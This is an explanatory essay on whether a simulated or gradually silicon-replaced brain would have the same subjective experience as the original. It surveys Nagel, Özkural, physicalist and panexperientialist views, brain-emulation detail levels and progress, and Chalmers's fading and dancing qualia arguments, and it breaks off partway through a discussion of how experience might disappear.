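# Would a simulated brain have the same experience as a biological one? Physicalist and panexperientialist answers

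## The question and the concepts it needs

A brain simulation is a computer program that represents the parts of a brain and computes, moment by moment, how they affect one another. Neuroscientists write such programs to study how brains work. Philosophers and some computer scientists ask whether a program would have any experience if it copied a person's brain in enough detail to respond as that person would, and whether that experience would resemble the person's own. "Experience" here means subjective experience, or what it is like to see red or feel pain.

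The computer scientist Eray Özkural (2014), in *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?*, labels the biological brain A and its digitized form B, and asks whether B's experience would be the same as A's, different, or non-existent. "Different" covers two very unlike situations, though, so it helps to count four answers:

- B has the same experience as A. When both look at a ripe tomato, the red is the same red.
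- B's experience has the same organization as A's but another texture. The tomato still stands out from its leaves, and red is still closer to orange than to green, yet the raw quality of each colour is unlike anything A has ever felt.
- B has an experience that no human being would recognize, either in its quality or in the way its parts hang together.
- B has no experience. The computer works out what a brain would do and feels nothing, much as a computer that simulates rain stays dry.

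### From the bat to the simulation

Özkural's title adapts that of *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, a famous essay on the mind-body problem by the philosopher Thomas Nagel (1974). Nagel proposed that an organism is conscious exactly when there is something it is like, for that organism, to be itself. He chose bats because they are mammals, so hardly anyone doubts that they have experience, and because most of them perceive the world by sonar, a sense that humans lack. A bat's brain correlates its shrieks with their echoes, which lets the bat tell the distance, size, shape and motion of things around it. A zoologist can learn all of this and still have no conception of what sonar is like for the bat. Imagining oneself with webbed arms, catching insects in one's mouth at dusk, doesn't help, because it only shows what it would be like for a person to behave as a bat does.

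Özkural takes Nagel to have set a limit on what humans can know, and he replies that the limit is mostly technological. Surgeons could in principle grow the bat's sonar circuitry inside a human brain and connect it to an implanted sonar device, and the patient would then find out what the bat's experience is like. This answers only part of Nagel's argument. Nagel argues that even forming a conception of the bat's experience requires taking up the bat's point of view, and he says in a footnote that he is not raising a problem about knowledge. The surgery, if it worked, would be one way of taking up that point of view. Nagel does write of something "we didn't and couldn't know" about the bat in a new preface to the fiftieth-anniversary reissue of *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (Nagel, 2024), but he calls this a subsidiary step. His main conclusion was that the subjectivity of consciousness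 stands in the way of reducing the mental to the physical.

Nagel thought that physicalism, the view that the mind is physical, could be true even though we don't understand how. He compared a physicalist to an ancient Greek philosopher who says that matter is energy, and who may be right but has no idea how it could be true. He also argued that a description of a mind's functional states cannot by itself capture experience, because the same description could apply to robots that behaved like people and felt nothing. He added that such robots might be impossible, because perhaps anything complex enough to behave like a person would have experiences, but that nobody could discover this merely by analyzing the concept of experience. If he is right, we need more than the fact that B behaves like A to settle whether B has experiences. We need some further theory or evidence.

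Özkural published a first version of his paper at a conference on artificial general intelligence in 2012 and revised it in February 2014. He thinks his question is harder than Nagel's in one respect, because B does not run on a nervous system, and easier in another, because B simulates a human brain rather than an alien one. He also thinks the question matters in practice, because people value their sensations and feelings and would want to know whether a digital successor lost them. He concludes that B probably has subjective experience, but that the experience may differ significantly from a human's. This is closest to the second answer, though it does not rule out the third. He calls his more detailed answers guesswork.

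### Texture and organization

Özkural explains texture by comparing it to transferring a 35 mm film to a digital file. The transfer replaces grains in a strip of emulsion with numbers, but the actors' positions and the placement of the cuts stay the same. He describes the film and the file as carrying the same information in different media. The organization of an experience corresponds to what survives the transfer, namely the relations among the parts, such as one sound being louder than another or a face being to the left of a window. Its texture corresponds to what the transfer replaces. He expects B to differ from A in texture because B's physical states are altogether different. For instance, B may have a string of binary digits where A has an electrical pulse travelling down a nerve fibre.

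The comparison clarifies the two words but gives little reason to believe that experience divides in this way. Someone who watches both versions of a film can notice the grain in one and its absence in the other, but nobody can watch A's experience and B's side by side. Film grain is also a pattern, so a scanner with fine enough resolution would record every grain, and the grain would then be part of the information that both versions share. If the texture of experience were like that, a more detailed simulation would capture it, and "texture" would just mean organization on a small scale. Özkural seems to need something stronger, a quality that depends on the physical material itself and that B therefore lacks however finely it represents A.

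Nagel offers some support for the idea that there is such a remainder. He ended his essay by proposing an "objective phenomenology", a set of concepts that would convey something of what seeing is like even to a person blind from birth. He thought these concepts might describe the structural features of perception but would still leave something out. The missing part sounds much like Özkural's texture, though Nagel acknowledges that this is a hunch.

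One might hope to settle the matter by asking B. Özkural thinks this would fail, and his reason has to do with memory. To remember a scene, on his account, is to bring back a brain state somewhat like the one that occurred during the scene. When B remembers A's childhood, B brings the state back in its own texture. B therefore has no memory of how being A used to feel, and nothing with which to compare its present experience. Shown the same view, A and B will both report that they see it as they always have, and B will add that the upload went well. So B's sincere report that nothing has changed is what one would expect on the first answer and on the second alike. (On the fourth, B would produce the same words without feeling anything.)

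### Experience without thought

Nagel and Özkural use the word "consciousness" differently. Nagel calls a creature conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. Özkural calls this "experience" and reserves "consciousness" for a richer condition that also involves reasoning, prediction, perception, awareness and self-reflection.

Özkural supports the distinction with a thought experiment in which an evil alien randomly shuffles all the connections in a sleeper's brain. The sleeper would almost certainly lose intelligence and memory, since both depend on the pattern of connections. But he writes that one is "forced to accept" that the victim would likely still have an experience, though a chaotic and meaningless one, perhaps like that of a glob of plasma. Experience would then not require thought. He also suggests that something as limited as a neural network that adds numbers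 might have experience without human-like consciousness.

The alien case rests on an unargued assumption that the scrambled brain still has experience. Someone who thinks that experience depends on how a brain is organized will say that the alien has destroyed the experience along with the intelligence. There is also evidence that living neural tissue is not enough for experience. Under deep general anaesthesia, a brain's wiring stays intact, but the person, as far as anyone can tell, feels nothing. The alien story will seem natural to someone already inclined to find experience everywhere, but it shouldn't do much to persuade anyone else.

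The distinction can hold without the story, since we can ask about raw experience and thought separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory* gives an everyday example that separates the two in the opposite way. A cyclist on the way to work crosses a bridge, follows a twisty path and avoids the oncoming traffic, then realizes that he remembers none of it. He was conscious in the sense that he was perceiving and steering the whole time, but in another sense he was on automatic pilot.

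The alien case reverses the simulation, because the alien keeps the brain's material but destroys its organization, while whoever builds B tries to keep the organization without the material. Anyone who thinks the scrambled brain still feels something thinks the material matters to some extent, and so has reason to ask what B loses by not having it.

### The positions

Özkural answers his question twice, first as a physicalist and then as a panexperientialist. Several neighbouring terms come up constantly in such answers.

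**Physicalism** is the thesis that everything is physical. Physicalists accept that storms, pains and law courts exist, but hold that they are nothing over and above the physical. A thunderstorm is an easy case, because once the air, water and electric charge are in place and moving as they do, nothing more is needed for there to be a storm. Physicalists think the same is true of a toothache.

**Supervenience** is one way to make this precise. Mental facts supervene on physical facts if there can be no mental difference without some physical difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) illustrates this with the philosopher David Lewis's example of a picture made of dots. The picture may be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of dots and gaps, and two pictures can't differ in symmetry without differing in at least one dot. However, two pictures can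 differ in hundreds of dots and both be symmetrical. Supervenience therefore allows A and B to differ physically without differing mentally.

**Token identity** and **type identity** are stronger claims, and their names come from two ways of counting words. A telegram that reads "love and love and love" contains two words if one counts types and five if one counts tokens. According to the token identity theory, each particular pain is a particular physical event, so this morning's toothache is a certain process in a certain head. According to the type identity theory, pain as a kind is one physical kind, so everything in pain has the same sort of process inside it. Hilary Putnam's objection to type identity is that physically very different creatures could all feel pain. Defenders of type identity, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Theory*, either restrict the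 identity to particular species or structures, or accept disjunctive kinds, so that pain is this process or that one.

Whether two processes count as the same kind depends partly on how finely we describe them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of hedges clipped into peacocks to suggest that the distinction between type and token is a matter of degree. From a distance, the peacocks on a hedge all have the same shape, but no two have the same arrangement of twigs. Likewise, A and B might be alike under one description and entirely unlike under a finer one.

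**Functionalism** is the view that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of what it does, regardless of what it is made of. In the simplified example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce anxiety, wincing, and a wish to be out of it. On this view, a silicon machine with a state that met that description would be in pain. Similarly, a valve amplifier and a transistor amplifier are both amplifiers because of what they do to a signal.

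**Computational functionalism** adds that the role is a computation. Its early form held that a mind is a system that follows a finite table of rules: if the system is in state *S* and receives input *I*, it goes into state *S′* and produces output *O*. A coin-operated turnstile follows a very short table. When it is locked, a coin unlocks it; when it is unlocked, a push lets one person through and locks it again. A steel turnstile and a plastic one can follow the same table, and computational functionalists think that neurons and chips can likewise share a vastly longer one.

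**Panexperientialism** is the view that experience is a fundamental feature of the natural world and exists throughout it. It is a form of panpsychism, the broader view that mentality of some kind is everywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism* explains that a panexperientialist need only hold that a pebble's fundamental parts have some extremely simple experience, even if the pebble as a whole has none. Özkural states the view more broadly, claiming that experience resides in every physical system. For B, his version implies that the computer has experience simply because it is a physical system, while on the more cautious version the computer as a whole might have none, like the pebble.

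### Can one hold both views?

Özkural thinks that physicalism and panexperientialism are compatible. The philosopher Galen Strawson has gone further and argued that physicalism entails panpsychism. Özkural reasons that if experience is a basic capability of every physical resource, then it is part of nature, like a star or a waterfall, and requires no soul or other non-physical ingredient. A human mind is then physical material, which already has experience, arranged so that it can also think. He considers this the simplest theory of experience that no experiment has disproved.

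Whether physicalism and panexperientialism are compatible depends on how strictly physicalism is defined. Özkural defines it as token physicalism, the view that every mental state is identical to some physical state. A panexperientialist can accept this, but so can a property dualist, who holds that every particular thing is physical but that some of these things have mental properties wholly distinct from their physical ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore concludes that token physicalism is too weak to count as physicalism. Panexperientialism could be compatible with token physicalism and still conflict with stronger forms of physicalism. The encyclopedia's article on panpsychism presents that view as a middle way between physicalism and dualism, and so as a rival to both.

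The remaining dispute is largely over what "physical" may include. Nagel left the term undefined but insisted that anything physical must be objective, which makes it hard to count experience as a physical property as things stand. Someone who drops that requirement and counts any property that matter turns out to have as physical can agree with Özkural.

### Three smaller questions

Özkural does not think that anyone can answer the main question in one step. He breaks it into three finer ones:

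1. How finely must the program represent A's brain before B is functionally equivalent to A, so that B works as A does and reacts to any stimulus as A would?
2. What part of an experience, if any, is owed to the living material in which it occurs?
3. Is some unusual physics essential to experience? The usual candidate is quantum coherence, the condition in which the quantum states of a system influence one another undisturbed by the environment.

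The first question is only about function, meaning which processes a program must reproduce to behave correctly, so physicalists and panexperientialists can give it the same answer, and Özkural says they should. The other two questions are about experience itself, and the two camps may disagree on them. The first question has to be answered before the others because "B" could name a program that tracks whole brain regions or one that tracks single molecules. Until someone specifies which, there is no definite B whose experience one could ask about.

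## How much detail of the brain a simulation must copy

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), written after a 2007 workshop on copying a human brain in software, lists eleven levels at which a program could represent a brain. From neuron populations downward, nearly every level keeps what is in the level above and adds finer detail.

| Level | What the program tracks | What it leaves out | Operations per second (estimates of 2008) |
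|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational modules | Information and the rules for processing it | All anatomy | none given |
| 2. Brain regions | Regions and the connections between them | Everything inside a region | none given |
| 3. Neuron populations | Activity averaged over time | When each neuron fires | 10¹⁵ |
| 4. Spiking neurons | Each neuron's firing and the changing state of its synapses | The currents that make it fire | 10¹⁸ |
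| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in small compartments of each cell | Most of the cell's chemistry | 10²² |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | Proteins and gene activity | 10²⁵ |
| 7–9. Proteins | Amounts of each protein, how proteins join up, where they sit | Individual molecules | 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ |
| 10. Single molecules | The position of every molecule | Quantum interactions | 10⁴³ |
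| 11. Quantum states | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | Very little | none given |

The estimates are for simulating a human brain at its natural speed. At the metabolome level, Sandberg and Bostrom divide the brain into 10¹⁶ compartments and track 100 chemicals in each. They allow 1,000 operations to update each quantity, 10,000 times a second, which gives 10²⁵ operations a second. At the level of single molecules, there are 10²⁵ quantities to update, 10¹⁵ times a second. Sandberg and Bostrom call the figures "quite debatable", but even a thousandfold error would be small compared with the gap between those two levels.

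Simulating a brain in finer detail takes more computing but requires less understanding of how the brain works. To simulate a brain as a set of connected regions, a programmer must know what each region does with its inputs, and nobody fully knows that. To simulate it molecule by molecule, the programmer mostly needs mechanics, which physicists understand well, and an enormous list of where the molecules are.

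Nobody could run a simulation at the finest levels of detail, so the project depends on being able to leave some detail out. This requires what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that above some cut-off, what happens on the larger scale doesn't depend on the details of the smaller one. Computers have this property, since one can work out what a processor will do from its bits without tracking the currents, but turbulent water lacks it, because small eddies change large ones. Whether the brain has it is an open question. Experimenters have swayed an animal's sensory decisions by stimulating single neurons, so small causes sometimes have large effects. In an informal poll, most people at the workshop put the cut-off somewhere between spiking neurons and the metabolome. Two hoped a coarser model would be enough, and two thought early attempts might have to include the states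 and positions of proteins.

### Özkural's answer

Özkural places the right level for functional equivalence at molecular interactions, at least those that distinguish one neurotransmitter from another. He argues that the levels and distribution of neurotransmitters influence behaviour, so a program without them would eventually act differently from A. He would leave out genetics and the general running of the cell. This comes closest to the metabolome on Sandberg and Bostrom's list, because his argument requires the amount and location of each chemical but not the path of each molecule.

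He adds that B would behave differently even if it got every spike and every change in the wiring right. Taken literally, this is hard to accept, because A's muscles move when spikes reach them, so if B's spikes always matched A's, B would send the same commands. A stronger claim is that a program without the chemistry couldn't keep the spikes right for long, because when A is frightened or in love, the chemical balance shifts and the same neurons respond differently to the same inputs.

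Even so, the influence of neurotransmitters on behaviour doesn't show that a program must simulate molecules. A model made of simple spiking neurons could include a dopamine setting that makes some cells fire more readily. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, grade models separately for how finely they describe a neuron and how many chemical modulators they include, so a model can be coarse in one respect and detailed in the other. Özkural allows for something like this, saying it is unknown whether a more abstract network would be enough and calling his own answer prudent.

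He gives physicalists and panexperientialists the same answer because the question is only about function. Suppose a drug makes A calmer by acting on certain receptors. A program that omits those receptors will not reproduce the change, whether or not receptors have some faint experience of their own.

Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a simulation's errors need only stay smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the simulation does something the original brain might well have done. They point out that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences at the start grow until two copies do different things. No program could therefore predict exactly what the original brain will do for long. Because the brain is noisy, the original itself would not do exactly the same thing twice.

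### Enough for behaviour, enough for experience

A simulation may copy A's brain in enough detail to reproduce A's behaviour but not A's experience. It's easy to infer the same experience from the same behaviour, since few people could talk for an hour with a perfect imitation of a friend and still doubt that it felt anything. Sandberg and Bostrom count it as one kind of success if the program's activity and responses are recognizably those of a particular brain, and as another if the program has the subjective states that the brain would have had. They plan for the first and set the second aside as too poorly understood.

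The difference between the claims is most obvious when a program copies only outward behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a language model trained on one person's diary. It might write just as the diarist does, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make something up. They call such a program a simulation and use "emulation" only for one that gets its outputs right by reproducing the causes inside the brain, at a chosen level of detail. Özkural's B is an emulation in this sense, so it differs from the diary model, but the chosen level may still not capture everything that experience depends on.

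Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, propose a precise way to ask about that level. Coarse-graining a system means grouping together all the states that differ only in ways one has decided to ignore. A temperature of 20 degrees, for example, groups together countless arrangements of air molecules. The critical level for consciousness is the coarsest description that still keeps every difference relevant to consciousness. Two systems that match at this level have the same experience, even if they differ in finer detail. At any coarser level, systems that differ in experience can look identical.

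They use the idea to reconsider the philosopher John Searle's well-known comparison of a simulated brain to a simulated hurricane, which gets nobody wet. They reply that a simulated pocket calculator really does add. A simulation preserves the pattern of steps, which is all that addition needs, but not the wind and water that a hurricane needs. Searle's comparison therefore works only for someone who already believes that experience is more like wetness than like addition. On their account, the dispute is about the level at which consciousness supervenes.

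They sort the main theories of consciousness by where each puts that level:

- the system's outward behaviour
- the computation it performs
- the causal structure of the physical machine
- the workings of a living organism
- the organism's dealings with its surroundings

Sandberg and Bostrom's table grades what a program represents, whereas Chandaria and colleagues grade what the running system itself must be like. A program rewritten to track molecules instead of spikes represents the brain in finer detail but still runs on the same sort of chips. If experience depends on the computation, then some row of the table may be enough, and it makes sense to ask which. If it depends on the machine's causal structure or on being alive, more detail won't help by itself, just as simulating a hurricane down to the last water molecule wouldn't make the computer wet.

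This shows where people disagree, but not who is right. Chandaria and colleagues also concede that a single critical level is an idealization, because a theory may set conditions at several levels. In these terms, Özkural's view, for example, would be that the organization of experience supervenes at a coarse level and its texture at a finer one, so B could match A at one level but not the other.

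### What coarse-graining a neuron can lose

A single neuron can show what such a redescription might discard. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's 1952 model, which belongs to the electrophysiology level, describes a patch of the cell's membrane with four changing quantities. One is the voltage across the membrane, and the other three represent how far its sodium and potassium channels have opened or become blocked. A spike is a brief surge in this voltage. It begins when enough sodium channels open for sodium to rush in and raise the voltage, and it ends when potassium flows out and lowers it again.

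At the spiking level, the simplest common substitute is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It keeps the voltage *V* and drops the channels:

τ · d*V*/d*t* = (*E* − *V*) + *R* · *I*

Here *E* is the resting voltage, *I* is the incoming current, *R* is the membrane's resistance, and τ sets how quickly the voltage settles. The equation doesn't produce spikes, so the programmer adds a rule that records a spike and resets *V* to *E* whenever *V* reaches a threshold.

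With a resting voltage of −65 millivolts, a threshold of −50 and a τ of 20 milliseconds, a steady input with *R* · *I* = 20 millivolts pulls the voltage towards −45. The voltage crosses the threshold after 20 × ln(20/5), or about 28 milliseconds, so the neuron fires about 36 times a second. With *R* · *I* = 14, the voltage levels off at −51 and the neuron never fires. For steady currents like these, a well-tuned rule can come close to the fuller model over a fairly wide range, and it takes far less computation.

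If both model neurons are held well below their resting voltage for a while and then released, the Hodgkin–Huxley neuron fires as it recovers, although nothing has excited it, because the low voltage has unblocked its sodium channels and closed many of its potassium channels. The integrate-and-fire neuron returns to −65 millivolts without firing. Two Hodgkin–Huxley neurons can both be at −65 millivolts with their channels in different conditions, one about to fire and the other not. The integrate-and-fire rule represents both with the same state, so it can't be used to predict which will fire. In a circuit where neurons inhibit one another in turn, as in some circuits for rhythmic movement, this omission could stop the rhythm.

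A programmer who knows about this rebound can restore it by adding just one variable for the slow recovery of the channels. Even if the improved rule gets the time of every spike exactly right, the program still doesn't represent sodium crossing a membrane or the electric field around the cell. By assumption, these omissions don't affect what B does, but they might affect what B feels, and we couldn't find out by comparing spikes.

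### McLean's case against a practical simulation

In *Is the mind a program?*, Euan McLean uses worries of this kind to argue against a practical version of computational functionalism. This version holds that a coarse-grained simulation of a brain would have the same conscious experience as the brain, even on an ordinary digital computer that fits on the Earth's surface and keeps up with real time. He distinguishes it from a theoretical version, which holds that an arbitrarily faithful simulation of a brain would be conscious.

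McLean argues that the practical version is true only if some description of the brain meets three conditions. It must be simple enough to run, which he thinks rules out describing atoms and molecules. It must encode every detail of the experience. It must also be causally closed, meaning that the described state at one moment is enough to predict the described state at the next. If *A*(*s*) is what remains of a brain state *s* after dropping the unwanted details, and the brain goes from *s* to *s′*, then the program must be able to compute *A*(*s′*) from *A*(*s*) alone. The integrate-and-fire neuron fails this last condition when it does not predict the rebound.

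Such a description would be the brain's software, and everything beneath it would be hardware. McLean doubts that the brain is divided this way. Engineers separate software from hardware so that many different machines can run the same program, but the separation uses more energy. A brain never has to run another brain's program, so natural selection would not have favored using that extra energy. Selection also builds new mechanisms from existing ones. McLean compares it to a hurried programmer who patches each new feature into old code until every part depends on every other.

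His main empirical example, drawn from work by the philosopher Rosa Cao, is ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. A simulation that replaced ATP with an average would leave out its role in signalling. ATP carries signals among astrocytes, cells that surround neurons and modulate their activity. It breaks down into adenosine, which quiets neurons and seems to be a main cause of sleepiness. Neurons also use it to make another messenger, cyclic AMP, which can alter a cell's response to its next input in less than a second. ATP's movement depends on temperature, ion channels and electromagnetic fields. The program must include all these influences to be closed, and then it is no longer simple.

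Commenters on the essay questioned how much closure McLean's argument needs. One observed that no useful description is perfectly closed, since a wiring fault can change what a laptop does, yet nobody includes wiring faults in a model of its software. McLean agreed that closure comes in degrees. Another commenter thought that a list of mechanisms that might matter was weak evidence, because fluctuations in ATP may only add errors, and the brain may have enough redundancy to compute the same thing anyway. McLean answered that with so many candidates, at least one is likely to matter. The commenter replied that McLean must also show that the ones that matter take a lot of computation to simulate. He or she guessed that a program with simplified versions of the secondary mechanisms would differ from the original person no more than that person differs from his usual self when badly short of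 sleep.

The point about computing requirements seems the strongest reply where behaviour is concerned. Modelling the neuron's rebound took one extra variable, and ATP's effects on firing might be captured by a few slowly changing quantities per cell. But if the program must track concentrations throughout the brain, then by the 2008 estimates it needs about ten million times as much computing as a spiking model. McLean has a stronger case about experience. Experimenters can test whether a neglected chemical changes how neurons fire, but they would need a theory of experience to conclude that leaving it out doesn't change experience.

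He argues only that a feasible simulation wouldn't have *the same* experience as the brain, and leaves for separate discussion whether it would have any. Özkural, who expects B to have an experience that may differ significantly from A's, could accept this conclusion.

### How far brain simulation has come

The number of simulated neurons is a poor measure of progress. In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich ran a network of 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses, roughly the size of a human brain, on a cluster of 27 processors. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days. To save memory, his program generated connections as needed instead of storing them, so Sandberg and Bostrom judged it "rather ill suited for brain emulation". In 2008 Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman published the large-scale model of the mammalian thalamocortical system that Özkural cites as a sign that abstract networks might suffice.

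The models that researchers can best compare with an animal are much smaller. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) simulated more than 127,000 neurons of the adult fruit fly using its connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections. Schons reports in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that they checked the model against circuits already known to control feeding and grooming in real flies. A model with the wrong wiring diagram could easily have failed this test, but feeding and grooming are a small part of what a fly does.

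The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and biologists have had their wiring diagram since 1986. Models of the worm now include ion channels and a simulated body, and they reproduce some of its movements. But Schons calls the resulting behaviour limited and often inaccurate. Gidney's *The Moral Status of Whole Brain Emulations* quotes David Dalrymple, who was working on a complete emulation of the worm and said he would be "extremely surprised" if this were still an open problem in 2020.

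Work on the mouse has split between models that researchers can check and large ones. In 2020 Yazan Billeh and colleagues simulated about 52,000 neurons of the visual cortex, inferred the connections from several datasets, and adjusted the model until its firing matched recordings from live animals. Because the fit partly results from this adjustment, it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. A newer simulation on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku covers the whole mouse cortex, with 9 million neurons at the electrophysiological level and 26 billion synapses.

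An earlier human-scale model, Digital Brain, has 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. Schons describes a basic human-scale run that took about 14,000 graphics processors two minutes to simulate one second. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) have since simulated 86 billion spiking neurons with 100 trillion synapses on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. Their main results concern how efficiently the simulation runs. They derive the large-scale wiring from magnetic resonance imaging, which doesn't show individual synapses, so the program has to fill those in. Like Izhikevich's program, it can regenerate synapses as it runs instead of storing them. The simulation has as many neurons as a human brain and roughly follows human brain anatomy, but it doesn't copy any particular person's brain, so there is no biological original whose experience it could share.

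Making a B for a particular A would take data that nobody has. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its neurons. Nobody has simultaneously recorded the individual spikes of more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain. Recordings of ordinary activity often fit several models with different settings, so a good fit doesn't show that a model works as the brain does. Most models still leave out neuromodulation, the slow chemical adjustment of neurons, which makes up much of what Özkural thinks B needs.

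Which biological details a faithful emulation needs is a central unresolved question, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. They want researchers to study it first in worms, fish larvae and flies, by collecting data on the wiring, chemistry and activity of the same individual animals. Sandberg and Bostrom had already suggested using such data to build the most detailed model possible, then removing details until its behaviour noticeably changes.

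## Replacing neurons one at a time

Instead of scanning A's brain and building B from scratch, surgeons might turn the brain into a machine a little at a time, while A is awake and talking. Philosophers have discussed this brain prosthesis thought experiment since at least 1980. In the version that David Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, describes, the operation goes like this:

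1. The surgeons take out one neuron and put a silicon chip in its place. Sensors on the chip register the electrical and chemical signals that would have reached the neuron. The chip works out how the neuron would have responded and passes that response to the neighbouring cells in electrical and chemical form.
2. They replace the neuron next to it. The two chips can now send each other digital signals, so the surgeons remove the converters between them.
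3. They carry on outwards. Within the growing patch of silicon, no neurotransmitter passes from cell to cell, and converters remain only along the border with living tissue.
4. They replace the last neuron. The skull now holds a network of chips, with converters linking it to the eyes, ears and muscles.

If other brain cells, such as glia, turn out to matter, the surgeons replace those too. Each chip has the same inputs and outputs as the neuron it replaced, so A behaves normally throughout and describes the taste of coffee as before. The question is what has happened to A's experience of that taste.

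### Moravec, Minsky and Searle

The roboticist Hans Moravec thinks a person's experience would not change if a simulation gradually replaced their brain. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), a robot surgeon works through the brain in layers, and a computer simulates each layer before the surgeon removes it. A button lets the patient switch between the living tissue and its simulation. In a passage quoted in The New York Review of Books, the patient tries the button, which should make no noticeable difference, and lets the surgeon make the connection permanent. The surgeon then clears away the disconnected tissue and starts on the next layer. By the end the skull is empty, yet Moravec assures the patient that "you have not lost consciousness, or even your train of thought". He means this as a practical proposal, and his *Dualism Through Reductionism* recommends such operations as a way for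 people to keep up with superintelligent machines.

Moravec's button can't show whether the simulation changes the patient's experience. A good enough simulation sends the rest of the brain exactly the signals the tissue would have sent, so the patient is bound to report no difference, whether or not there is one.

Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, agreed with Moravec. In the interview *Consciousness is a Big Suitcase*, he calls the idea of a separate world of subjective experience "just an excuse" for not having adequate theories of how brains work. If he is right, a machine that reproduces all the brain's processes also reproduces whatever experience the brain has.

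John Searle often appears as the spokesman for the opposite verdict, that experience would fade away, and Özkural presents him in that role. Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), is more guarded. He asks you to imagine that your brain is deteriorating and you are going blind. Doctors restore your sight by implanting chips in your visual cortex, then add more and more until you can hear them rattle when you shake your head. He describes three possible outcomes:

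- Your mental life continues exactly as before.
- Your experience shrinks while your behaviour stays the same. The doctors hold up a red object, and you want to cry out that you can't see anything, but you hear your own voice telling them that you see a red object. Eventually you experience nothing at all, and the voice goes on talking.
- Your mental life continues, but you gradually lose control of your body, until the doctors take you for brain-dead.

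Searle says that nobody can rule out an unchanged mental life or a fading one a priori. He uses the three stories to argue that consciousness and behaviour are distinct, so either could conceivably exist without the other. But he thinks it "empirically absurd" that silicon could actually duplicate all the causal powers of neurons. In his view, that rules out an unchanged mental life, though he doesn't predict a fading one instead.

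### Chalmers's two arguments

Chalmers asks what would happen under the actual laws of nature. He grants that a machine with a brain's organization and no experience is conceivable, but so is a world without relativity, so conceivability doesn't settle his question. He defends a principle of organizational invariance, which says that if a system has conscious experiences, then any system with the same functional organization, at a fine enough grain, has experiences of exactly the same quality. A system's functional organization consists of the number of parts it has, the states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the other parts and on input from outside. It doesn't matter what the parts are made of. The grain must be fine enough to determine how the system is disposed to behave, and Chalmers expects that the level of individual neurons is fine enough.

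Some opponents of the principle think that a silicon brain would feel nothing, and others think it would feel something different. Chalmers answers each group with an argument about "qualia", the qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. The fading qualia argument is for those who think that silicon would feel nothing:

1. Suppose that Robot, a silicon system, has the same functional organization as a conscious person but no experience.
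2. Then a series of systems leads from the person to Robot, each with a little more silicon than the last and all with the same functional organization.
3. Somewhere along the series experience disappears. Either it vanishes all at once, at the replacement of a single neuron, or it fades.
4. It is very unlikely to vanish all at once, because no known fundamental law contains a sudden jump of that kind.
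5. If it fades, then some system partway along has faint experiences but judges them to be vivid, although it is rational and nothing in its thinking has malfunctioned.
6. It is very unlikely that a rational, conscious being could be so wrong about its own experience.
7. So Robot very probably has experience after all.

Chalmers calls the system in step 5 Joe and places him at a basketball game. Joe exclaims about the bright red and yellow uniforms but sees tepid pink and murky brown. He complains of a throbbing headache when he feels only a twinge. People's experience does dim as they fall asleep, but their functioning also changes, and they don't insist that they are wide awake.

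Chalmers also rejects Searle's case of a patient who knows he is going blind but can't say so. He argues that if every part of Joe's brain is doing what it did before, nothing in it could correspond to a new feeling of horror. The same pattern of activity would have to accompany enjoyment of the game before the replacement and horror after it.

Even if this argument succeeds, it shows only that Robot feels something. Robot might still see blue where the person sees red, because the systems between them could then have intermediate colours, as bright and varied as the originals, and would make no gross mistakes about them. Özkural's B, with its different texture, escapes in the same way. The dancing qualia argument is meant to close this gap:

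1. Suppose that a person sees red when looking at an apple, and that a silicon counterpart with the same functional organization sees blue.
2. Line up the systems with 10 per cent of the brain replaced, 20 per cent, and so on. Ten steps are too few to get from red to blue without a noticeable jump, so some two neighbours differ in only a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences.
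3. Give the neighbour with more neurons a spare silicon circuit like the other's, with a switch that connects either the neurons or the silicon to the rest of the brain.
4. Flipping the switch then changes the experience, say from red to blue, and flipping it again changes it back.
5. The functional organization is the same in both positions, so the person forms no new judgement, such as "the apple just changed colour".
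6. It is extremely unlikely that a rational person who is paying attention could fail to notice so large a change.
7. So the silicon counterpart very probably sees red too.

Chalmers adds that the molecular details of a living brain change from moment to moment. If colours depended on such details, they might be changing before our eyes now. He admits that the switch can't test for differences too slight to notice, or for differences that come from speed alone, since a circuit that runs much more slowly than the rest of the brain won't work as part of it. He considers it arbitrary to suppose that speed alone could turn red into blue.

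In 1995 David Chalmers thought the dancing qualia argument was stronger than the fading qualia argument, but he has since changed his mind, according to Andreas Mogensen's *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025). This is awkward for anyone who wants to show that B's experience has the same texture as A's, because the fading argument doesn't address texture.

### How experience might disappear

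Sebastián and Martínez, in a 2024 paper that Mogensen discusses, deny that a sudden disappearance would require a strange law. They imagine that the vividness of experience, *H*, obeys a smooth equation:

d*H*/d*t* = *L* · *H* + *H*³ − *H*⁵

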